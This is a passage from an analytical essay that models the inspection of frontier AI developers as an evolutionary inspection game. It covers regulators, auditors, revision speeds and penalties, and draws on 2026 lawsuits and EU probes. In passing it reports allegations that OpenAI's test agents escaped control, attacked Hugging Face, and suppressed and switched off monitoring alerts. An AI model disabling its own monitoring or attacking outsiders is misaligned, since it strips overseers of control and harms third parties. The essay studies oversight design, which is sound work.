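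California's attorney general opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws in its heading, not SB 53. OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the suit seemed to single the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI, but over ChatGPT's effects on children and vulnerable users, not frontier safety rules. The advocacy groups' November suit against the five companies seeks a court order and also rests on unfair competition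 law.

The EU moved more slowly in public. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August. In October, Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the office had sent its first formal requests for information, on security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the office reportedly judged insufficient. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

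Those investigations might not succeed, because the AI Act exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment, but legal experts had doubted in October that the Act extends that far.

In the inspection game, an inspector decides whether to inspect without knowing what the other side has done, but in this record the authorities acted after the companies had disclosed the incidents. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face days after the attack began. For a monitor who waits for a victim or a company to report an incident, one known incident is enough to make an investigation worthwhile, even if violations are rare. The deterrence threshold applies to routine checks, most of which may find nothing, and there is much less public evidence about those.

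### The starting rate depends on the duty

Applying the rare-strategy result requires knowing whether the starting violation rate x0 is above or below k/r. There are so few developers that x0 can take only a few values, and which one it takes depends on the choice of duty.

California's AB 2013 also requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. Sokhansanj noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had posted theirs, while xAI had challenged the law in court, and that the state had not yet enforced it. In March 2026 a judge refused to block enforcement while the case continued, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). A developer can sue over a law and still comply with it, so even here the number of violators might be zero. Outsiders can also easily check whether a document has been published, so x0 should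 be low for this kind of duty.

Whether a developer follows its safety framework is harder to verify. If the February allegation against OpenAI was correct and nobody else was in breach, x0 was 12.5% (one in eight). If the duty is to keep test agents from attacking outsiders, two companies failed in the summer, so x0 was 25% with eight developers or 40% with five.

| Duty counted | Developers in breach, if the allegation or the legal theory holds | Rate with N = 8 | Rate with N = 5 |
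|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the published safety framework (February 2026) | 1 | 12.5% | 20% |
| Keep test agents from attacking outsiders (summer 2026) | 2 | 25% | 40% |

With k/r at 25%, as in the running example, the starting rate is below, on or above the threshold depending on the duty and on whether Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral are counted. Nobody has measured k/r for AI monitors, so the comparison only illustrates how sensitive the prediction would be. If two of eight developers violate and one of them stops, the model's limiting forecast changes from a coin toss to universal violation.

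Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies against the eight voluntary commitments that companies made to the US government in 2023. They turned each commitment into a list of criteria and checked them against what each company had publicly disclosed. The average score was a little over half, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. The average score for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

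The study measures disclosure, so a company that guards its weights well but publishes nothing about it scores zero, as does one that leaves them unprotected. The share that scored zero, 11 out of 16 or 69%, is far above the threshold in the example, but it is closer to an upper limit on how many companies broke that promise outright. The study doesn't show how much lower the real figure is.

### Violations that nobody sees

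Hidden breaches cause an error in the opposite direction. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it refused to give the attorney general details of all the incidents it knew about. The advocacy groups' complaint describes reports in which the number of incidents under investigation at several companies grew from dozens to hundreds to thousands. These are claims by parties to lawsuits, and a loss of control isn't automatically a breach of a legal duty. Still, a public count made in June 2026 would have missed nearly all of these incidents.

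In the model, x is the share of developers that violate, not the number of incidents, so 80 incidents at OpenAI make one violator, just as one incident would. If those 80 had been spread over all eight companies, x would be 100%. For comparing x with k/r, the number of companies involved matters more than the number of incidents, but it is harder to obtain from a single company's disclosures.

Monitors can respond only to violations they detect. If three of eight developers violate but monitors can detect only one of them, inspection has the same payoff as if the violation rate were 12.5% instead of 37.5%. This raises the deterrence threshold, just as a lower detection probability λ does.

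Concealment also weakens the part of the model in which developers copy violators who do well. A rival can see that OpenAI or Google released an AI model early, but it may not know that a skipped test was the reason. The violations that become public are mostly those that ended badly, which developers in the model would not copy. Secrecy would therefore slow both imitation by developers and the response of monitors. It is unclear which effect is larger, and the answer probably differs between duties. Employees who change companies take some knowledge of shortcuts with them, while anyone can see on the first day that a public document is missing.

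### Eight developers and two monitors

Suppose, despite these problems, that eight developers and two interchangeable monitors behave exactly as the model prescribes. Imitation requires at least two monitors. The payoffs are those of the running example (g = 4, p = 10, k = 1, r = 4), and one monitor inspects at the start. Ishikawa and Fontanari did not publish results for this case, so the figures below are new calculations from the transition probabilities in their appendix.

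Start with one violator. In any step, five changes are possible:

| Change | Probability in one step |
|---|---|
| A compliant developer starts to violate | 5/144 |
| The violator starts to comply | 9/144 |
| The idle monitor starts to inspect | 4.5/144 |
| The inspecting monitor stops | 9.5/144 |
| A developer starts to violate and the monitor stops, both at once | 1/144 |

For the second entry, for example, the model must pick the violator from eight developers (1/8) and the inspecting monitor from two (1/2). The comparison draws are then certain to be a compliant developer and the idle monitor. A penalized violator always copies a compliant developer in this example, so the probability is 1/16, or 9/144.

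The numerators add up to 29. In the remaining 115 cases out of 144 nothing changes, and those steps can be ignored because they only cost time. Let ρ1 be the probability that violation eventually dies out from one violator, ρ2 the same from two, and so on. If the violator complies, violation has died out. As in larger populations, violation is certain to die out once both monitors inspect and certain to take over once both are idle. So

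ρ1 = (5ρ2 + 9 × 1 + 4.5 × 1 + 9.5 × 0 + 1 × 0) / 29 = (5ρ2 + 13.5) / 29

Two violators can become three or one, which gives

ρ2 = (8.57ρ3 + 15.43ρ1 + 9) / 42

There is one such equation for each number of violators from one to seven. With eight violators, nobody is left to copy compliance, so ρ8 is zero. Solving the seven equations together gives the fourth column of the next table. The last column gives the results for a penalty of 100.

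| Violators at the start | Violation rate | Prediction with very few inspectors | Probability that violation dies out, p = 10 | The same, p = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | takes over | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 25% | at the threshold | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 37.5% | dies out | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 50% | dies out | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 62.5% | dies out | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 6 | 75% | dies out | 0.86 | 0.88 |
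| 7 | 87.5% | dies out | 0.83 | 0.86 |

The threshold no longer determines the outcome. The rare-strategy result predicts that violation takes over when there is one violator, but here it dies out with probability 0.56. With three violators, which is across the threshold, that probability rises only to 0.62.

The threshold still has some effect on the monitors' behaviour. With X violators, the probability that the idle monitor starts to inspect is 4.5X/144, and the probability that the inspecting monitor stops is (12 − 1.5X)/144. These are equal when X is 2, which is the threshold k/r. With two monitors, a single switch permanently settles whether both inspect or neither does, and the threshold affects only the odds of each outcome. If the switch happens while there is one violator, the probability that both end up inspecting is 30%. With two violators it is 50%, and with four it is 75%.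 In a large group of monitors that was still very small relative to the number of developers, almost all would inspect or almost none would.

Developers can also all end up behaving the same way before the monitors do. With one violator, 9 out of every 29 changes are that violator giving up, which ends violation at once. This is why one violator is no more dangerous than two, although monitors are much less inclined to inspect when there is only one. Seven violators do slightly better than six because only one compliant developer remains, and if that one switches, nobody is left to learn compliance from.

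The penalty matters more than the starting rate for most of the table. Multiplying the penalty by ten raises the probability that a single violation dies out from 0.56 to 0.93. When there is one violator, 87% of the changes are then that violator giving up, because monitors change their behaviour much less often than penalized violators do. The order also reverses, so that violation is now more likely to die out if it starts with one developer than if it starts with four. In the limit of very few inspectors, the penalty has no influence.

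The starting point for the monitors somewhat favours compliance. With two monitors, the only inspection rate between 0% and 100% is 50%, which is above the 40% threshold, so a violator initially loses 1 on average. With three monitors and one inspecting, the rate would be 33% and violating would be profitable at first. Because adding one monitor changes the result, it shouldn't be relied on much as a forecast. The calculation is better evidence against using k/r as a dividing line for eight companies than for any probability in the table.

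### One monitor can't be everywhere

Small M causes another problem, even in large populations, because the model pairs each person subject to inspection with one randomly chosen inspector. The chance of inspection is therefore y, the share of inspectors who inspect, however many inspectors there are. If there are two inspectors for 1,000 people and both inspect, all 1,000 are certain to be inspected.

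This is possible because each inspector makes so many visits. In the time it takes for each of the 1,000 people to have one turn on average, each of the two inspectors has 500. The inspectors also react quickly to the violation rate because every visit is an opportunity to copy. Their speed therefore depends on the model's assumption that an inspector can make any number of visits, however few inspectors there are.

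A simple correction is to let each active monitor examine at most c developers in a given period, without duplicating a colleague's work. The chance of inspection becomes

yMc / N = yαc

as long as this is below 1, and violating pays whenever yαc is less than g/p. If αc itself is less than g/p, violating pays even when every monitor is at work.

If 100 inspectors can each check two people in a population of 1,000, they can cover at most 20% of it. A violator in the running example then gains 4 and faces an average penalty of 2, so violation spreads whatever the inspectors do. The penalty would have to exceed 20 to stop it. With only two such inspectors, coverage falls to 0.4% and the penalty would have to exceed 1,000.

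This changes the rare-strategy result in the limit where it was supposed to hold. If capacity per inspector stays fixed while inspectors become very scarce, violation takes over whatever its starting rate. It still takes over from below k/r because inspection collapses, and it now also takes over from above k/r because inspectors can reach almost no developers even if they all inspect. The penalty matters again because it determines how much coverage is enough to deter violation.

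With eight developers, two monitors who can each examine four companies can reach all of them, but inspecting each company once isn't enough. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that changes to an AI system can make an accurate conclusion misleading within days or weeks. It also describes four levels of assurance, the first of which corresponds to current best practice. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and the two highest levels are not yet feasible.

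The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days. California alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of escaped agents in the weeks before the attack. Suppose that a monitor observes testing at each of the eight companies for one week in every 13-week quarter. In the model, y would be 100% because the monitor inspects every company, but a violation confined to a single week would have only a 1 in 13 chance of being observed. To deter it, the penalty would have to be more than 13 times the gain. Even the maximum European fine, 3% of annual turnover, would deter such a violation only if the gain were less than a day's revenue.

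Records can improve these odds, because a monitor who reads a whole quarter's logs does not have to be present when something goes wrong. This works only if the logs are complete. According to Boone, California's suit cites OpenAI's own report from early October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off.

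## Whether monitors adapt faster than developers

Inspection collapses so early in Ishikawa and Fontanari's model only because each inspector gets many more chances to change strategy than each inspected person does.

### Where the inspectors' speed comes from

At every step, one member of each side gets a chance to change strategy by copying. With N = 1,000 inspected people and M = 10 inspectors, each inspected person gets a chance once every 1,000 steps on average, and each inspector once every 10. An inspector's revision rate, meaning how often these chances come, is therefore N/M = 100 times as high as an inspected person's.

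In the running example, the violation rate takes 1,650 steps to rise from 10% to 25%. In that time, an inspected person reconsiders 1.65 times on average, and an inspector 165 times.

This is a modelling convention, not a finding about small agencies. Other models set the revision rate directly. *Population Games With Erlang Clocks* (2022) describes the traditional approach, in which every player has a random clock of the same average speed and may change strategy when it rings. *Approximation Properties of Evolutionary Dynamics in Continuous-Time Finite State Space Games* (2026) also uses clocks of the same average speed. *Dynamic Population Games* (2021) gives each population its own rate, which a modeller can choose regardless of the population's size.

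In *The Red Queen and King in finite populations*, Veller, Hayward and colleagues (2017) modeled two finite, interacting populations. The larger population gets proportionally more turns, so its individual members are no slower than the smaller one's. A hundredfold difference in individual speed would require a hundredfold difference in generation time.

One good reason to expect members of a small group to learn faster is that each of them meets the other group more often. *The Cultural Red King Effect* (O'Connor 2017) studies this in bargaining between a minority and a majority. Each minority member meets majority members far more often than the reverse, so the minority adapts faster, an observation O'Connor credits to Bruner. Inspectors are in a similar position. If 10 inspectors visit 1,000 people once a year, each inspector sees 100 cases and each person sees one inspector. The inspectors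 could notice within weeks that violations are rare, whereas the people they visit learn very little about their chances of getting caught.

The argument is weaker for AI. If two monitors share eight developers, each monitor makes four visits for every one a developer receives, so the monitors' advantage in experience is a factor of 4, not 100. If an assessment takes a month, giving a monitor more developers lengthens the queue without adding experience. The effect also depends on how players learn. O'Connor reports that it disappears if players switch to whichever strategy currently has the highest payoff, because the size of the payoff no longer affects how fast a strategy spreads.

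### Ten inspectors at equal speed

Let s be the revision rate of one inspector divided by that of one inspected person. The inspectors' replicator equation becomes

dy/dt = s · y(1 − y)(rx − k) / Δ

and the quantity that stays constant around the cycle becomes

H = y^(g/s) · (1 − y)^((p − g)/s) · x^k · (1 − x)^(r − k)

Ishikawa and Fontanari's model is the case s = 1/α. If everyone revises equally often, s = 1 and the equations no longer depend on the population ratio, so the orbit is the same as for two populations of equal size.

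In the example with 10 inspectors, half of them active, and 10% violation at the start, having both sides revise their strategies equally often raises the lowest number of active inspectors from about 0.0002 to about 2.5. The share of inspectors who are active swings between 25% and 57%, and the violation rate between about 8% and 51%, so both strategies on each side have a fair chance of surviving the first loop. The number of active inspectors drops below one only when inspectors revise their strategies about eight times as often as the people they inspect.

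Ten people are still a small group, so chance would probably eliminate either inspecting or idling within a few cycles. But the starting violation rate would no longer be much help in predicting which one disappears, so the deterrence threshold k/r would lose most of its predictive value.

### When developers adapt faster

Suppose developers revise much more often than monitors, so that s is close to zero. Developers respond almost at once to the inspection rate, which barely changes in the meantime. They do better to comply if the rate is above g/p and to violate if it is below.

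If inspection starts above g/p, nearly all developers soon comply, and in a finite population the last violator disappears. The monitors then find nothing and gradually stop inspecting, but developers keep complying because no violator remains to copy. If inspection starts below g/p, the last compliant developer disappears instead. All the monitors eventually inspect and penalize every developer, but developers keep violating because no compliant developer remains to copy.

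We can use H to calculate how much faster than monitors developers must adapt for violation to die out. In the running example, with the same start as before, violation is lowest when inspection has fallen from 50% to 40%. During that fall, 4 ln y + 6 ln(1 − y) rises by 0.20, so ln x + 3 ln(1 − x) must fall by 0.20/s. If developers revise ten times as often as monitors, violators fall to about 10 in 1,000. If they revise thirty times as often, violators fall to about 0.2 in 1,000, so violation almost certainly dies out.

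| | Monitors much faster | Developers much faster |
|---|---|---|
| First to settle on one strategy | Monitors | Developers |
| Violation dies out if | x0 is above k/r | y0 is above g/p |
| Payoffs that affect the outcome | Inspection cost and reward | Gain and penalty |

The penalty matters again when developers are faster. Suppose 30% of monitors inspect at the start. With a gain of 4 and a penalty of 10, the inspection threshold is 40%, and everyone ends up violating. Raising the penalty to 20 lowers the threshold to 20%, and everyone ends up complying. This is close to what Becker expected. The number of violators at the start doesn't affect the outcome as long as the population is large.

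In all four outcomes, the slower side ends up with the best reply to whatever the faster side settled on, as in Vieira and Fontanari's game about lying. Veller and colleagues find the opposite for antagonistic games, where faster evolution is an advantage. In their long-run analysis, mutation keeps bringing back lost strategies, so the faster side can always respond again. Vieira and Fontanari look at who is ahead once neither side can change any more, and being slower is an advantage only in that case.

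### Eight developers and two monitors at four speeds

The case of eight developers and two monitors, one of them inspecting at the start, lies between the two limits. In the model, each monitor revises four times as often as each developer, but the seven equations for this case also work with other revision speeds. The table gives the resulting probabilities that violation dies out, using the payoffs of the running example.

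| Violators at the start | Monitors much faster | Monitors 4 times as fast (the model) | Equal speeds | Developers much faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| 6 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| 7 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.35 |

Whether near-universal compliance is a risk or a protection depends on whether monitors or developers reconsider more often. When monitors are very fast, violation is more dangerous the rarer it is at the start. The reverse is true when developers are very fast. At equal speeds, the starting number of violators makes little difference, except when it is one or seven.

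A single violator benefits from fast monitors because the active monitor may stop inspecting after one visit to a compliant developer. Slow monitors keep inspecting out of habit, so the violator is likely to be penalized and stop violating before they stop inspecting.

The results in the last column are reassuring because inspection starts at 50%, above the threshold of 40%, and slow monitors keep roughly the rate they start with. Under the maximum European fine, a violation worth a week's revenue puts the threshold, g/p, at 0.64, which makes a 50% starting rate too low. Violation then spreads from one of eight fast-moving developers to all of them with probability 0.44, compared with 0.02 in the running example.

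### A heavier penalty makes slower inspectors

Speed also depends on how readily players copy their peers when they get the chance. Ishikawa and Fontanari calculate the probability of copying by dividing the payoff difference by a constant Δ, which is the same for both sides. In the running example, raising the penalty from 10 to 100 raises Δ from 6 to 96, so the probability that an inspector who found nothing copies an idle colleague falls from 1/6 to 1/96. The higher penalty therefore makes inspectors 16 times slower to adapt, even though they neither pay nor receive it.

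They chose a shared constant to couple the two sides' timescales. Vieira and Fontanari did the same, and in their game one side adapts faster than the other only because of the constant.

An equally simple rule would give each side its own constant: the larger of g and p − g for developers, and the larger of k and r − k for monitors. A complier who compares payoffs with an uncaught violator, and a penalized violator who compares payoffs with a complier, then copy with these probabilities:

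| | Complier copies violator | Violator copies complier |
|---|---|---|
| p at least 2g | g/(p − g) | 1 |
| p between g and 2g | 1 | (p − g)/g |

All of these depend only on the ratio g/p, so a gain of 4 with a penalty of 10 gives the same results as a gain of 40 with a penalty of 100. Under the shared constant, monitors are ten times slower in the second case, which is why Ishikawa and Fontanari found that a penalty had to be large in absolute terms, not just relative to the gain. With separate constants, the absolute size of the penalty has no effect as long as it exceeds the gain.

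Raising the penalty while the gain stays fixed still changes g/p, so it could still matter. To see how much, return to 1,000 people and 100 inspectors, with both rates starting at 50% and a gain of 4. H, adjusted for the separate constants, gives the low point of violation in the first loop:

| Penalty | Fewest violators, shared constant | Fewest violators, separate constants |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 71 | 73 |
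| 10 | 78 | 79 |
| 50 | 8 | 67 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 65 |

With separate constants, no penalty, however large, brings the number of violators below about 61. Monitors respond to the drop in violations at their usual speed, and with penalties of 50 or 100 practically all of them stop inspecting while dozens of violators remain, after which violation takes over. A penalty of 5 still makes the idle inspectors disappear first, so the light-penalty end of the U-shaped policy landscape remains. The heavy-penalty end, which Ishikawa and Fontanari present as restoring the deterrent effect of punishment, is lost at this population ratio.

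The shared constant has some support, since people with more at stake may well react faster. Veller and colleagues repeat an old comparison from biology, in which the rabbit runs for its life and the fox only for its dinner. But their model gives each population a separate parameter for how strongly it responds to payoffs, while a shared constant fixes the relative strength of those responses in advance by comparing the two sides' payoffs directly. Suppose that a developer could lose $1 billion on balance from a violation, and that a catch is worth $10,000 to an official after costs. An idle official who compared payoffs with a successful colleague would then copy that colleague once in 100,000 comparisons. It seems very unlikely that officials would almost stop learning from one another because the companies they supervise are rich.

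### How quickly developers and monitors move

Nobody seems to have measured revision rates for AI developers or their monitors. The dates of model releases, assessments and enforcement actions give a rough idea of the pace.

Segreto (2026), in *The Release Clock*, a personal newsletter, collected the dates of 67 flagship releases by seven developers. Anthropic's average gap between releases fell from 116 days in 2024 to 55 in 2025 and 29 in the first half of 2026. OpenAI's fell from 103 to 52 to 35 over the same periods. The industry-wide average gap fell to 8 days, but Segreto attributes much of that to the larger number of companies, so the single-company figures are the relevant ones here.

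The newsletter isn't fully reliable. It reports that Meta released no frontier language model after April 2025, but a table of models by the research organisation Epoch AI includes Meta's Muse Spark from April 2026. But the same table supports the newsletter's two main figures. It lists seven Anthropic release dates between 5 February and 24 July 2026, on average 28 days apart, and six for OpenAI between 5 February and 9 July, on average 31 days apart.

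Outside assessors work at a similar pace or somewhat slower. METR (2026) published its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 on 12 March, 29 days after the date of the report. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.6 in between. METR (2026) took longer to assess the AI research and development section of a February risk report. It published that assessment on 8 May, three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, and concluded that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion.

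Public enforcers take months:

| Interval in 2026 | Approximate length |
|---|---|
| Between Anthropic's releases, first half of the year | 1 month |
| From Anthropic's sabotage report to METR's review | 1 month |
| From the AI Office's new powers to its first formal requests for information | 2 months |
| From OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack to California's lawsuit | 4 months |
| From the AI Office's new powers to reports that it was preparing formal investigations | 4 months |

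These intervals do not measure how often developers or enforcers revise their strategies. A developer can decide at each release whether to run a required test, but if it treats ten releases in a row the same way, it has not changed its strategy. A lawsuit in November may carry out a decision that an attorney general made in August, so a long case does not prove that the enforcer is slow to change course. California opened its investigation within weeks of the disclosure.

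The figures don't suggest that monitors adapt much faster than developers. Ten inspectors would have to reconsider about eight times as often as the people they inspect before inspection was likely to disappear on the first swing. If developers decide about once a month, monitors would have to reconsider every four days. Public enforcers seem, if anything, slower than developers, which would make the inspection threshold g/p more relevant than k/r.

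Slow cases also create a problem that the model leaves out, because it applies the penalty in the same step as the violation. A developer that skips a test gains at once and may be penalized only months or years later. At the pace of early 2026, a competitor could release about four models between the disclosure of an incident and a lawsuit, and the court's decision would come later still. Competitors that copy whatever has worked so far would see the gain without the penalty. During that time, the inspection rate would effectively be zero for them, even if every violator were eventually penalized.

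*Frontier AI Auditing* argues that AI development has outpaced the institutions that should check it. It therefore proposes that audit findings expire automatically once their key assumptions no longer hold. It would reserve periodic deep assessments for things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, and use automated monitoring for the faster-changing parts of a system. Major releases and serious incidents would trigger extra reviews.

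### Monitors that can change course within days

Some monitors may already be quick enough to matter. METR carried out a brief investigation of how the agents behaved in the Hugging Face attack, an incident for which nobody could have scheduled an assessment. It also assessed how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in October 2026, and according to Globaia it published the result on 5 November. Embedded assessors already have access to a company, so they can turn to a new question without negotiating a new contract. (Publication is another matter. Globaia notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.)

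Such monitors could satisfy the model's assumption, which would be a problem. An assessor who can move staff to a new incident within days can also withdraw them just as quickly from a developer where they have found nothing. If several assessors did this and copied one another, inspection of a compliant developer could collapse in the way Ishikawa and Fontanari describe.

However, a monitor that checks often may rarely reconsider whether to keep checking. Suppose an automated system scans a developer's logs every hour under a one-year contract. It inspects thousands of times, but whoever pays for it decides only once a year whether to continue. In the model, the revision rate is one per year, and a few quiet months don't reduce inspection at all.

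Stopping and restarting inspections can also take different amounts of time, but the inspection game gives inspectors the same revision rate in both directions. *Population Games With Erlang Clocks* mentions an extension of the standard framework that would allow for this difference by letting a player's revision times depend on the current strategy. When violation starts below k/r, inspection declines until violation reaches k/r, so the lowest level of inspection depends only on how fast monitors stop. How fast they restart determines how far violation then climbs. In the ten-inspector example, if inspectors stop at the model's speed, inspection falls to 0.0002 inspectors no matter how quickly they could resume. If they stop at the same speed as developers revise but resume much faster, inspection falls only to about 2.5 inspectors, and violation starts to fall soon after it passes 25%.

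A regulator that moves its AI specialists to other work when violations seem rare can withdraw faster than it can return. It can reassign them in a week, but to resume inspections it may have to recruit and train new staff in competition with the companies it supervises. An embedded assessor with a fixed-term contract is a better arrangement, because it can't easily leave before the term ends and its staff can follow up an incident the next day.

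## What monitors gain from catching a violation

In Ishikawa and Fontanari's model, a monitor is paid only for catching a violation. A monitor on a fixed-term contract is paid whatever it finds, so it keeps working even when it catches nothing. The deterrence threshold k/r moves or disappears when a monitor's incentives differ from those in the model.

Two additions cover most real cases. Let d be the detection probability that Kolokoltsov and colleagues write as λ. Let f be whatever the monitor gains from inspecting regardless of the result, such as a fee or an avoided reprimand. If a share x of developers violates, an inspection brings the monitor on average

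f + xdr − k

and inspecting pays when x is above

(k − f) / (dr)

When f is zero, the threshold is k/(dr). If f is larger than k, the monitor gains from inspecting even when nobody violates. If dr is smaller than k − f, the threshold is above one, so the monitor loses money by inspecting even when everybody violates.

### Inspections that miss things

Suppose that checking one developer costs a regulator $200,000 in staff time, and that proving a violation is worth $1 million to it in budget and standing. If inspections always find violations, the regulator breaks even at a threshold of 20% of developers violating. If inspections find only 40% of violations, the threshold rises to 200,000 / (0.4 × 1,000,000) = 50%, or four developers out of eight. At a 20% detection rate, the regulator breaks even only if every developer violates, and at lower detection rates the expected gain from an inspection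 never covers its cost.

A more expensive inspection can have a lower threshold. If a $300,000 inspection finds 75% of violations, the threshold falls from 50% to 40%. Better access would make monitors more willing to inspect, as long as it raises d by a larger factor than it raises k. Current assessments are probably far from the point where more access would stop doing that. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that outside assessors rarely get more than a few weeks and often get only days, with much less computing power and staff than the developer's own safety teams.

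Inspections can also find violations that aren't there. *Imperfect inspection games over time* (2002) includes both kinds of error, the miss and the false alarm. If a monitor collects r for a false alarm too, and a compliant developer triggers one with probability a, the threshold becomes

(k − ar) / ((d − a)r)

For the regulator with 40% detection, a false-alarm rate of 10% lowers the threshold from 50% to 33%, and a rate of 20% lowers it to zero. The regulator would then keep inspecting a fully compliant industry, but only because it is rewarded for false alarms. Developers would also have less reason to comply, since they could be penalized even if they did. Penalizing false alarms is a possible remedy, but *How Policing Incentives Affect Crime* (2021) finds that stronger penalties for wrongful arrest can increase crime while reducing false positives. Where officers have very little accountability,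 however, a limited increase in it reduces both.

### Four kinds of monitor

An official on a fixed salary, whose agency must inspect every developer once a year, earns nothing extra from a catch. With r at zero, k/r is undefined and the official's choice depends only on f. If superiors check that the inspections take place, skipping one is worse for the official than doing it, so inspections continue however few violations turn up. If nobody checks, the official gains nothing from inspecting and stops, however many violations there are. The violation rate has no influence in either case unless it affects the agency's budget. If a legislature cuts funding after a few years with few catches, the agency has a reward for catches that its staff don't have.

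An attorney general who gains publicity, political standing or a larger budget from cases most closely matches the model's inspector. For that office, k is the time of lawyers and investigators. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, which followed the company's own disclosure, suggests that the threshold for such an office is below one, but doesn't show how far below. An office that acts when it is nearly certain of a case might not run routine checks when one developer in five is in breach.

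When the developer pays the auditor, the fee covers the cost of an audit, so the audit takes place whatever the violation rate. The auditor still chooses how carefully to look. Extra effort costs k, and r, the gain from catching a violation, may be negative because a damaging finding can lose the auditor the next contract. If r is negative, careful work isn't worthwhile at any violation rate, and it becomes less attractive as violations increase. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns of "rubber stamping" under this arrangement, citing financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. It suggests that insurers or regulators could pay instead, since an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. It doesn't recommend a particular model because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work.

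Nonprofit assessors are the hardest to classify. Finding problems builds their reputation and serves their mission, but they may also value a credible report that finds none, which makes f positive. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that assessors need the developer's goodwill to get access to future models, and may feel pressure to soften their conclusions. If the risk of losing access outweighs the value of a finding, r is negative for them too. Even a nonprofit that doesn't care about access has limited staff, so its k includes the other assessments it gives up. Assessors choose projects partly by the system's expected risk and partly by what they can learn, so a developer with a clean record may become a lower priority, much as it would for an inspector who earns a bounty.

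| Monitor | Cost k | Reward r for a catch | k/r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried agency with a duty to inspect | Staff effort | None | Undefined |
| Authority that gains from cases | Lawyers' and investigators' time | Publicity, standing, budget | Below one if it would act on a known violation |
| Auditor whom the developer pays | Effort beyond the minimum | Often negative | No usable threshold; careful work never pays |
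| Nonprofit assessor | Staff time, other assessments forgone | Reputation and mission, minus the risk to access | Probably below one; above one if r is positive but small |

These are guesses about motives, since nobody has measured k or r for any monitor of AI developers. But only the authority that gains from cases clearly has the incentives that the rare-strategy result requires.

### Bova, Di Stefano and Han's market for audits

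Governments can choose what they pay monitors for. *How Policing Incentives Affect Crime* quotes a 1974 article in which Becker and Stigler say they think rewarding successful enforcement is preferable to penalizing weak enforcement. In *Both eyes open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) compared similar options for AI auditors and favored the penalties.

The model has 50 auditors and 50 AI companies. The companies race to bring a new AI capability to market. Skipping safety work makes a company faster but risks a disaster. For some parameter values, called the dilemma zone, society would be better off if all companies did the safety work, but competition pushes them to skip it.

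Each auditor chooses between high and low quality. A high-quality auditor detects an unsafe company with probability 0.6 in the main example and earns 1 less than a low-quality auditor, who detects nothing. When an auditor catches an unsafe company, the company must slow to half the speed of a safe one. Companies see the auditor's quality before they act and have three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, or safe only under a high-quality auditor.

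The government can't observe quality directly. It can pay a bounty for each unsafe company that an auditor catches, which Bova and colleagues call an adversarial incentive. Alternatively, it can pay every auditor and take the money back if the auditor missed an unsafe company, which they call a vigilant incentive. With a payment of 1.2, their formulas give auditors these payoffs:

| Companies' behaviour | Bounty: high quality | Bounty: low quality | Vigilance: high quality | Vigilance: low quality |
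|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under high quality | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

In Bova and colleagues' model, auditors and companies copy members of their own group with higher payoffs, and very occasionally one of them tries a strategy at random. Bova and colleagues calculated how much time the two groups spend in each combination of strategies in the long run. Under the bounty, no auditor invested in quality, and companies in the dilemma zone remained unsafe. Under pay for vigilance, high-quality auditing became common in the dilemma zone and unsafe behaviour fell, but some low-quality auditing and unsafe behaviour remained.

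The payment for catching a violation had to exceed 1, the cost of quality, and expected welfare jumped at that point. Much larger payments reduced welfare again, because auditors then slowed companies down when society would have preferred speed. For the same reason, a detection rate of about 0.6 worked better in the model than a perfect one. A government regulator that always inspected at high quality eliminated unsafe behaviour in the dilemma zone but caused far more of this overregulation.

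Two of the results against bounties are weaker than they look. With 60% detection, a bounty of 1.2 earns an auditor an average of 0.72 per unsafe company. High-quality auditing costs 1, so it would lose money even if every company were unsafe (the threshold k/(dr) is 1.39). The bounty would have to exceed 1.67 to give an auditor any reason to start. Bova and colleagues also found that paying 20% of the incentive as a bounty destroyed the benefit of paying for vigilance, whereas paying 10% weakened it only slightly. If the total stays at 1.2, a 20% share leaves 0.96 for vigilance, just under the cost of quality, and a 10% share leaves 1.08, just over it. The benefit may therefore have disappeared because too little was paid for vigilance, not because the bounty itself did harm.

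### Why the catches run out

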